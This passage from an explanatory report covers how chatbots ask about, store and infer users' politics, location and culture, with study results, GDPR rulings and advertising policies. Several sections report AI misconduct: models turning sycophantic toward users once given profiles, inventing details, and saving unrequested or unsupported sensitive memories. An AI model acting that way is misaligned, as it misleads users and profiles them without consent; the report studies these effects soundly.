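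Information from past conversations can keep a chatbot from asking questions it still needs to ask. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) wrote 30 requests for advice and ten fictional user profiles, and tested five models with and without a profile. With a profile, every model mentioned fewer of the relevant things it didn't know. Llama 3.3, for example, went from 1.76 per answer to 1.09. The share of answers with made-up details rose from at most 1 per cent to between 3.7 and 11.7 per cent. However, the grading model also rated the answers with a profile more useful and found less harmful advice in them.

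Litvak and Liu then gave the models a list of six kinds of information about a person, such as health, deadlines and dependants, with the gaps marked "unknown". In one case, a 67-year-old cancer survivor wanted a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse recommended vaccines. With the profile alone, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter. With the list added, it first asked whether he had spoken to his oncologist. Across the five models, the list roughly doubled the number of relevant unknowns raised in the answers, but the answers were rated slightly less useful. A developer could similarly add "country: unknown" to a system prompt, although Litvak and Liu did not test that.

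Newer models ask users questions in some settings, especially during long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked an average of 1.71 times in the work sessions where it asked anything. Its questions were specific, such as which quarter's data to use. Claude tended to ask a single, broader question and got better results, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the better results to its questions alone.

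### Does asking help?

People generally like a chatbot that asks sensible questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google had 130 Americans discuss a health concern of their own with two chatbots. One was ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a clarifying question in 8 per cent of its first replies. The other was a version trained to ask, which did so in 88 per cent. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The second chatbot also had a different screen layout, which may explain part of the difference in ratings, and the study measured satisfaction, not whether the health information was correct.

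The placement of a question also matters. In an earlier round of interviews, Sayres and colleagues tested a chatbot that mixed its questions into long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. A question about the user's country could likewise go unanswered if it appears deep in a long answer. The final version put the questions in the main column and the answer so far in a separate column beside it.

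Training a chatbot to ask better questions may improve its questions more than its final answers. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), human judges favoured a specially trained model's questions by 42 per cent and its finished outlines by 28 per cent.

Asking users questions first has a less obvious drawback, which Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Each participant used an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock, with a written list of requirements. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's three recommendations in advance, and two of them each broke one requirement. For instance, the assistant proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be in place within a week.

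Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60 per cent of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46 per cent. Some of this difference was reasonable, because their recommendations matched preferences they had just stated, while the other group's matched randomly chosen preferences. But they also accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations, compared with 39 per cent. At those rates, asking questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of faulty answers for users to accept fewer of them.

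The evidence that the questions made people miss errors is less certain. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they pointed out the planted mistake. The clearer evidence is that people who answered questions identified 23 per cent of the mistakes in parts of the decision they had been asked about, but 37 per cent of those in other parts. Someone who has just told a chatbot that she works in Melbourne may therefore be less likely to check whether the deadline it gives her is the Australian one. Repeating the country next to the deadline would at least let her see both together.

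### How voting advice applications ask about politics

Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, are the established way to ask people about their politics. The organisers choose a set of policy statements and collect the positions of parties or candidates on them. A voter then responds to the same statements, and the application ranks the parties or candidates by how closely they agree with her.

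Applications calculate the match in different ways. A common method counts agreement as 1, a neutral answer as 0.5 and disagreement as 0, and adds up the distances between voter and party:

match = 100 × (1 − Σ *wᵢ*|*vᵢ* − *qᵢ*| / Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the voter's answer to statement *i*, *qᵢ* is the party's position and *wᵢ* is the statement's weight, normally 1. Identical answers give 100 per cent and opposite answers to every statement give 0. The table shows an invented example.

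| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Build new nuclear power stations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cap rent increases | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the questionnaire contains only the first three statements. Party A's distances from the voter are 0, 1 and 0.5, which gives a match of 50 per cent. Party B's are 1, 0 and 0, which gives 67 per cent, so the application puts Party B first. If the organisers replace the nuclear statement with the one on rents, Party A rises to 83 per cent and Party B falls to 33, although nobody's opinions have changed. Weights can also reverse the order. With the original three statements, a voter who counts the minimum wage double gets 63 per cent for Party A and 50 for Party B.

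The percentages therefore depend heavily on the questionnaire. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), a study of Smartvote, shows that for many voters the best-matching candidate scored below 70 per cent, and that top scores varied with the candidate's party. It is also hard to tell whether a recommendation is right. Researchers often check whether the top recommendation belongs to the party the voter already prefers, but this assumes the voter knows which party represents her best.

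A voting advice application has advantages over a chatbot that asks for someone's party. The application asks about policies, so the voter doesn't have to pick a label. She can see every statement that counted, and her replies affect a ranking she asked for, whereas a party affiliation saved in a chatbot's custom instructions could affect its answer to a question about inflation six months later.

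### Should a chatbot ask about politics?

One objection to asking users about their politics is that the chatbot would use the replies in its answers. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed the answers, more in some models than in others. Sarah Cen, the study's lead author, suggested starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation shape later ones.

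Models also use personal details that are irrelevant to the question. In an example from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model explains gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. That comparison is harmless, but a model that used a user's stored party affiliation in the same way could slant its explanation of unemployment figures.

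Asking users about their politics also raises privacy concerns. In some countries, people can lose their jobs or worse over their political opinions, and European data protection law gives such opinions special protection. Answers that a chatbot stores can also be shared. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may pass relevant parts of a user's custom instructions to the developers of plug-ins she uses, and that it uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless she opts out. Deleting an instruction doesn't remove it from earlier conversations, which she has to clear separately.

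Another problem is that the categories may not fit the user. Asking "Democrat or Republican?" doesn't work for someone in Munich, and neither label fits a union member in Houston who wants higher wages and less immigration. A longer list would fit more people, but a chatbot that treats the chosen label as a full account of someone's views will still be wrong about many of them.

The best argument for asking users about themselves is that guessing may be worse. A chatbot can infer a user's politics from her past conversations without telling her, and she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about. If it asks her, she can decline to answer or change her reply later. But this argument holds only if the chatbot stops guessing when she selects "prefer not to say", because otherwise the question doesn't protect her. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that users who do reply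 may check the chatbot's answers less carefully.

The rule for clarifying questions also supports asking about party less than asking about country. A wrong guess about a dismissed worker's country can make her lose her case, but the right answer seldom depends on how she votes. Her politics could matter if she wants help with a speech or a letter to a politician, but the chatbot can ask which position she wants to argue for, and it doesn't need to keep her reply once the writing is finished.

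## Building a user profile from memory and inference

A chatbot can learn a lot about a user without asking any questions. A user profile is the information that a chatbot holds or infers about a user and can use when answering. The company stores part of this profile, which the user can often read. The model guesses the rest from the user's wording while it answers, and no settings page lists those guesses.

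### What the companies store

The simplest kind of memory is a list of short notes, such as "The user is vegetarian". ChatGPT still offers such a list, but its newer memory keeps updating a broader summary of the user, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude sorts its notes by topic and adds to them during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude takes that into account in her next chat.

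Like ChatGPT, Claude can retrieve old conversations. On paid plans, it searches past chats when a user refers to one. Retrieved chats can include context that a note leaves out. For example, a user might have asked for vegan recipes for a visiting sister, while the note contains only "vegan".

Connected accounts give a chatbot information that the user never typed into it. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Woodward (2026) says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the connections are off until the user turns them on.

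Chatbots usually infer a user's location from the network address. ChatGPT may use it to estimate the user's country, state or city, and may pass that estimate to outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Gemini always collects the user's general area, either from the network address or from a home or work address saved in the user's Google account, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Sharing the device's precise location is optional with both. If a worker in Melbourne writes in Persian, her network address is a better guide than her language to which country's employment law applies. The address would mislead a chatbot if someone from Munich asked about his job while on holiday in Texas, or if a VPN made a user's connection appear to come from another country.

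Stored details can also change what a chatbot reads before it answers. In OpenAI's example, a user has mentioned that she is vegan and lives in San Francisco. When she asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". A stored political detail could narrow a search about taxes in the same way, and the user would see only the results of that narrower search.

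### What users can see and change

Users of all three chatbots can turn off memory or start a temporary chat that doesn't add to it. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before it starts.

It is hard to find out what information a chatbot has about a user. ChatGPT shows a summary of this information that the user can correct, and sometimes lists sources under an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out and that the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer. Claude's settings list its saved topics, and the user can read, edit or delete each one.

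Deleting a detail from a chatbot's memory often takes several steps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring a detail up but doesn't delete the original. To erase a saved memory completely, a user must remove the note, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that contains the same detail. Deleting a Claude conversation also leaves behind the memories made from it. For details from a connected app, Google tells Gemini users to delete the chats that mention them and disconnect the app, because the information could come back from either source.

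The companies differ most in how they treat politics. By default, Claude doesn't save political views, religion or health to memory. Users can allow all such topics with one switch, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves immigration status or criminal history, even on request, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. These limits apply only to memory, so a search of past chats could still turn up a political remark. Gemini's memory may use sensitive information from earlier chats, and OpenAI says only that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

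OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unless the user asked, but the product may not have followed it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly Americans and Europeans, who had donated their data. Only 4 per cent of the memories followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". About 7 per cent contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, and 54 per cent of the participants had at least one such memory. The 7 per cent figure is rough because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. The study covers ChatGPT's older list of notes, not the newer summary.

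### How well models guess

Even without memory, a model can guess a lot about a user from ordinary wording. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a message that never names a country. The writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and has paid 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. Together, these details suggest Qatar.

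By 2023 researchers had shown that language models could guess personal details from public Reddit posts. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella studied private conversations, collecting the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

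The model named the right country for about 81 per cent of the volunteers, whereas always answering "India", the largest group, would have been right for 43 per cent. When the model was right, it usually needed only the first 5 per cent of the person's history. The filter didn't target place names, so mentions of local cities or banks probably helped. This makes the result a weaker test of hidden clues, but a real chatbot would have those names too.

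The model correctly identified the country of 95 per cent of the Indians, 81 per cent of the Brazilians, 75 per cent of the Nigerians and only 53 per cent of the Pakistanis. When it got Nigerians and Pakistanis wrong, it often took them for Americans or Britons, citing their fluent English or technical skill. A programmer in Lahore could therefore get American tax advice from a chatbot even after months of conversations with it. The model also identified only half of the women as women, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

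For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also tested religion and voting preference. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model finds the members of each group without including other people. Guesses of religion from ChatGPT histories scored 0.71. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu, and in a sample with that share, a program that always answered "Hindu" would get the same score. YouTube searches scored higher, at 0.83, so connecting an account may reveal more about someone's religion than her chats do. Voting preference was among the hardest traits to guess, with a best score of 0.52, from ChatGPT histories.

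American party politics is an easier test because there are only two answers. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. GPT-4o scored 0.65 from a single Debate.org argument, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Combining its most confident guesses about the same person improved its score. With this method, it reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit using only posts outside political categories.

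On Debate.org, the models inferred a person's party almost as well from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75), and science and health were not far behind. Sports, music and fashion were less revealing, although the models did pick up on names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. GPT-4o's scores ranged from little better than chance on its least confident answers to above 0.8 on its most confident ones.

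These scores would be lower for ordinary users, because the Debate.org users had declared a party and the Reddit users were popular commenters in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Suppose that 40 of every 100 chatbot users support neither party, and that a model sorts 80 per cent of the others correctly. If it assigns everyone a party, it will be right about only 48 of the 100. GPT-4o and the Llama model are old by now, and newer models may guess better, but any model that assigns everyone a party will still be wrong about the people who support neither.

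### How a wrong guess lasts

A chatbot's wrong guess about a user can do more harm if memory carries it into later conversations. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check ChatGPT's memories against what users had written. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana".

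The same mistake matters more in politics. Suppose a man in Munich asks a chatbot to shorten a trade union leaflet about a pay dispute. The leaflet is for his sister, and he has never joined a union, but the chatbot saves "User is active in a trade union". A month later he asks whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and the chatbot spends most of its answer on studies that found little effect. The answer doesn't mention unions, so he sees nothing to correct. When he asks a follow-up question about those studies, the chatbot saves "User is interested in workers' rights". It now has two notes that seem to confirm each other, but both result from his sister's leaflet.

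How long a wrong note about a user's politics lasts depends on how often he can see its effects. Suppose the note influences 40 answers, and he notices something odd in one answer out of 20 and corrects the chatbot half of those times. The chance that the note remains uncorrected after all 40 answers is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the chatbot had instead wrongly noted that he loves steak, he might notice in every second answer, because it would keep suggesting steakhouses. The chance would then be 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. Users are therefore likely to correct wrong guesses about food long before they correct wrong guesses about politics.

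Google acknowledges similar problems in Gemini. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini may infer that a user enjoys heavy metal because she bought her brother concert tickets. It can also miss corrections, and suggest a steakhouse a week after a user has said he doesn't usually eat steak. Woodward gives the example of a father who dislikes golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because he goes there for his son. Google says Gemini aims to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. None of Google's examples is about politics, so they don't show how often Gemini gets a user's political views wrong.

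### What a profile does to the answers

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having information about a user makes a model more agreeable. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Penn State University, had 38 American college students replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. It kept each student's messages and its replies in one long conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, money and health. Seventeen students called themselves liberal or very liberal, 11 conservative or very conservative, and 10 moderate.

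The first test measured agreement. The researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have asked about them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no information about the student, with the student's raw conversation history, or with a short profile that a model had compiled from that history. GPT-4o judged each answer, counting it as too agreeable if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time.

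The table shows how often each model was too agreeable when it had no information about the user, and the estimated percentage-point change when it had some.

| Model | No information | With raw history | With stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
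| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Unlike the raw history, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Information about the students also seemed to matter little. Unrelated conversations of the same length, with nothing about the student, made Llama 15 points more agreeable, Gemini 9 and GPT 4.1 Mini 5. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

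The second test measured whether models mirror a user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the American government could adopt on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, once with the student's raw history and once without it. The students saw both versions in random order and rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

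Having the history made no significant difference to the average rating, which rose by 0.18 points for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT. The result depended on whether the model had worked out the student's politics. The researchers had each model describe the student's views, and students considered GPT's description accurate in 71 per cent of cases and Claude's in 45 per cent. The models often declined to guess. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT when the model had a very accurate picture of the student's views than when it had none.

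The two kinds of flattery seem to have different causes. Almost any added text can make some models more agreeable, but a model can mirror a user's politics only if it has information about them. The political effect was small and based on just 38 students. Students also rated the two versions differently in 48 per cent of pairs, but this alone is weak evidence of personalisation, because a model asked twice for "one policy" may give two different policies. The study didn't compare pairs of answers written without any history.

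The researchers didn't test stored profiles on the political questions, although profiles had the largest effect on agreement. They also built the profiles themselves, because the developer interface doesn't include the companies' own memory features. The study therefore doesn't measure how much the real memory features in ChatGPT or Gemini shift political answers. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant rise in agreement from either the history or the profile, so a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

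### European law on political profiles

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other things. A company may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a chatbot, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. The list does not include a company's "legitimate interests", which can justify much ordinary data processing.

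The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted this rule broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain officials to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, "User helps at Green party events" is sensitive even though it doesn't state an opinion.

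Two later rulings bring the rule closer to what chatbots do. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the ban applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the medicines were only probably for the buyer. A false note that the man in Munich belongs to a union could therefore fall under Article 9 as well. Zaman and Garimella are right that people can hardly use their rights against an inference they never see. They also argue, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, that the GDPR offers virtually no protection against inferred data, but given these rulings that claim is too strong for political opinions.

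These rulings concerned a public register, a social network and an online pharmacy, and how they apply to chatbots is untested. Article 9 seems clearly to cover a saved note about someone's political party. It is less clear whether it covers a guess that the model makes during a single answer and never records. It is also unsettled what counts as explicit consent. Google tells European users that it relies on consent for Gemini's memory, but it also lists legitimate interests as a basis for using past conversations to give more relevant answers. A court might not accept a general memory switch as explicit consent to process political opinions. Claude's separate switch for sensitive topics comes closer to explicit consent, although it covers health, religion and politics together.

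A newer EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if the data came from the person concerned and she explicitly consented to that specific use. Even with her consent, they may not use profiling based on political opinions or other sensitive data. The regulation would cover a party's paid message inside a chatbot. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary answer about tax policy, even one that leans towards the user's views, because nobody is placing an advertisement. A sponsored answer that mixes information with a campaign's message would be harder to classify.

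### Advertising

The companies' rules on advertising differ. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users if that changes. However, it may use data about products that a user adds to her Google shopping cart from Gemini for advertising, depending on her settings. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, but not near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

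Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its platforms, though it left out the EU, Britain and South Korea at launch. It said it would not use conversations about political views, religion or trade union membership to choose advertisements. Google and Meta both stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the new EU regulation on them took full effect.

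Rules that exclude political conversations don't prevent political targeting. Lee and colleagues found that a model could often identify someone's party from posts about religion, science or health. A company could ignore every conversation about politics and still show Democrats and Republicans different advertisements, because the interests it uses for targeting differ between the two groups.

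## Adapting answers to a user's culture

To fit an answer to a user's culture, a chatbot has to work out the user's background and then use it in the answer. A model can be good at working out the background but poor at using it. For example, a user who mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac has given a strong cultural cue, but the chatbot may still give her the room temperature in Fahrenheit.

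### Recognising a background and using it

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested the two abilities separately with a dataset called CAPRI. They start from a formula for how an answer should depend on the user's background:

P(*y* | *X*) = Σ P(*y* | *X*, *B*) × P(*B* | *X*)

Here *X* is the conversation so far, *y* is a possible answer, and *B* is a possible background, which the researchers treat as a country. P(*B* | *X*) is the probability that the user has that background, given the conversation. P(*y* | *X*, *B*) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, given the conversation and that background. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each possible background and adds up the results (Σ) to get P(*y* | *X*), the overall probability of that answer given the conversation.

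Suppose a mention of Fnac makes it 90 per cent likely that the user is French and 10 per cent likely that she is American. If the chatbot always uses Celsius for French users and Fahrenheit for Americans, the probability of Celsius is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the chatbot uses Celsius for French users only 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. Even if the user were certain to be French, the probability would then rise only to 0.6.

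CAPRI contains 4,992 English conversations about 172 images. Each ends with a question about the image, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Most of the questions concern units of measurement or currency, because a country usually has one standard, so the answer can be marked right or wrong. Britons mix metric and imperial units, so Miao and colleagues left Britain out of the questions on distance and room size.

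Each conversation has six versions, with increasing levels of cultural cues. The first is only the question, and the second adds a conversation without cues. The third stops after one cue, such as a first name or a phone number in the local format, and the fourth stops after two. The fifth is the whole conversation with both cues, and in the sixth the user says which country she is from.

The models could name almost no users' countries without a cue, but they named about 80 per cent correctly after one cue and nearly all after two. They chose the right unit 30 to 60 per cent of the time without a cue, since a model can guess, and this rate rose much more slowly with more cues. The prompt had told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When people who had lived in the countries played the part of the chatbot, they chose the right unit in 91 per cent of the conversations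 they saw.

Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering closed most of the gap. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped less. Even with this instruction to infer the background, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models had a clear gap.

Most of the models were small. The only commercial one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google built for quick replies, and the largest of the others had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The gap shrank as models got larger, so today's leading chatbots probably do better, but CAPRI doesn't show by how much.

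Translating the conversations didn't fully solve the problem either. In a small test on prices, Korean, French and Portuguese made the user's country obvious, but one Qwen model still gave 29 per cent of its answers in US dollars when given only the question. Adding two cues reduced this to 5 per cent.

A chatbot's answer can change after a cue without adapting to the user's culture. When Miao and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the time on a clock, a single cue changed some answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. An auditor who only compared answers with and without the cue would count this shared shift as cultural adaptation, so auditors have to compare countries with each other.

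### Telling a model to answer as someone from a country

Values are harder to adapt than units because people in the same country disagree about them. The usual method is cultural prompting, or telling the model to answer as someone from a given country. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested it on five OpenAI models for 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was an average human being, born and living in a particular country, and asked it ten survey questions on subjects such as respect for authority. They then placed its answers on a map of national values, with one axis running from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

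With GPT-4o, cultural prompting cut the average distance between the model's values and a country's from 2.42 to 1.57, and it improved the match for 71 per cent of countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default values were already close to those of both countries, and the instruction may have replaced them with a caricature of each country's values.

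Mentioning a country also helps newer models unevenly, and the wording matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries. They compared three ways of mentioning the country: "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" and "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The table shows the percentage of the original gap between the model's answers and the country's answers that each wording closed. A negative number means the gap grew.

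| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2 | 6 | 11 |

The gap could never close, because each model gave one answer to each question, while people in a country answer differently from one another. If 60 per cent of a country choose one of two options, the best single answer is still 0.4 away from the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini's figures also leave out the questions it wouldn't answer, which were about a fifth of all questions with the third wording.

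The models adapted best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overstated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Three of the four models again adapted best to Jordan, while answers for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little or got worse. The models seem to reproduce large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small ones.

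"I am from Jordan" is the wording closest to what a user might say or a chatbot might have in its memory, but it had the weakest effect on three of the four models. This may not be a fault, because a woman from Jordan who asks whether divorce is wrong hasn't asked what most Jordanians think. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should change its answer for her.

Following a country's attitudes could harm some users. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English, which matched earlier findings about people. A Chinese speaker with serious depression might prefer advice that is less typical of Chinese attitudes but more likely to get her treated.

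### Variation within a country

If 60 per cent of people in a country hold a view, a chatbot that assumes every user from that country holds it will misrepresent the other 40 per cent. This may still be an improvement on a default taken from another country, which might have suited only 40 per cent. But to be right about more than 60 per cent of users, the chatbot needs information about the individual user as well as the country.

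A chatbot could instead assign the view at random to 60 per cent of users and the opposite view to the rest. Its answers would then match the national survey exactly, but it would be right about an individual user only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Differences between countries can also make individuals from those countries seem more different than they are. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a policy in one country and 40 per cent in another. Two people picked at random, one from each country, will agree 48 per cent of the time. In another 16 per cent of cases, the person from the first country will oppose the policy and the person from the second will support it, the reverse of the majority view in each country.

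Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured how values varied among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference was 0.306 between groups within a country, such as age groups or regions, and 0.354 between countries. Someone's country was therefore only a little more informative than their age or region. The contrast might be greater with countries further apart than these four, and small groups produce noisy averages, which can inflate the differences within a country.

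Personal questionnaires weren't much better at predicting what people would decide. Yao and colleagues also asked participants to rank the values that mattered in particular situations. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants ranked conformity above independence on questions about law and rights, but put independence well ahead on personal life choices. A chatbot that stored "values tradition" about a user could easily apply it to a question where that user puts other values first.

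Some methods of cultural adaptation deliberately remove the variation among people in a country. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) gave models descriptions of a country's norms and found that models with stronger reasoning matched the country better. The most effective descriptions used the most common answer to each survey question. One described Americans as holding core religious beliefs about God, heaven and hell, although tens of millions of Americans don't hold those beliefs.

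### Losing the individual

Adding details about a user, such as age and occupation, can replace a national stereotype with a narrower one. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey had answered 55 questions. In one condition, the models received a short profile with the person's age, education, occupation, social class, continent and immigration status. In another, they read an invented conversation about careers or investments that revealed similar details. The profile listed a continent instead of a country, so the study is about demographic groups more than nationality.

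The profile made the predictions more accurate for five of the seven models. The correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own rose from 0.58 to 0.61. To see whether the models' answers reflected the individual or the group, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the model's answers or the person's own were closer to the typical answers of the person's group. GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81 per cent of people. Across the five models that had improved, the figure ranged from 55 to 83 per cent. It was about 50 per cent when the researchers used another group member's answers in place of the model's. The rates for these five models fell when the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so the pull towards the group's typical answers depended on the real groups.

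Zhong and colleagues describe this as sacrificing individuality for accuracy. That is a little unfair, because someone who knows only a stranger's age, job and social class can hardly do better than guess what is typical of such people. But the models may also neglect evidence about the individual when it is provided. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81 to 93 per cent when the researchers added statements about the person's actual values, such as scepticism of government.

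Conversations weakened the pull towards the group. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32 per cent, and three of four models showed a similar change on 80 real conversations. Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should keep a history of interactions instead of demographic labels. However, GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual's. Their correlation with people's real answers fell to 0.54 after the career conversations and 0.57 after the investment ones, both below the 0.58 it achieved with no information about the person.

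The same person could also get contradictory answers. One question was how much confidence a respondent, a 57-year-old Serbian clerk, had in elections, from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("none at all"). Llama 3.1 8B chose 3 when given his profile and 1 after the career conversation. It chose 1 again after the investment conversation, but explained that he had no confidence at all. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the smallest models in the study, but GPT-5.1 was inconsistent too. Its profile-based and conversation-based answers for the same person were only 15 to 18 per cent closer together than answers for two different people.

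Models can also exaggerate a group's stereotypes when they play one of its members. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a chatbot that, when told to play a 50-year-old African American woman, talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the 141 people in the study talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

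### Stereotyped recommendations

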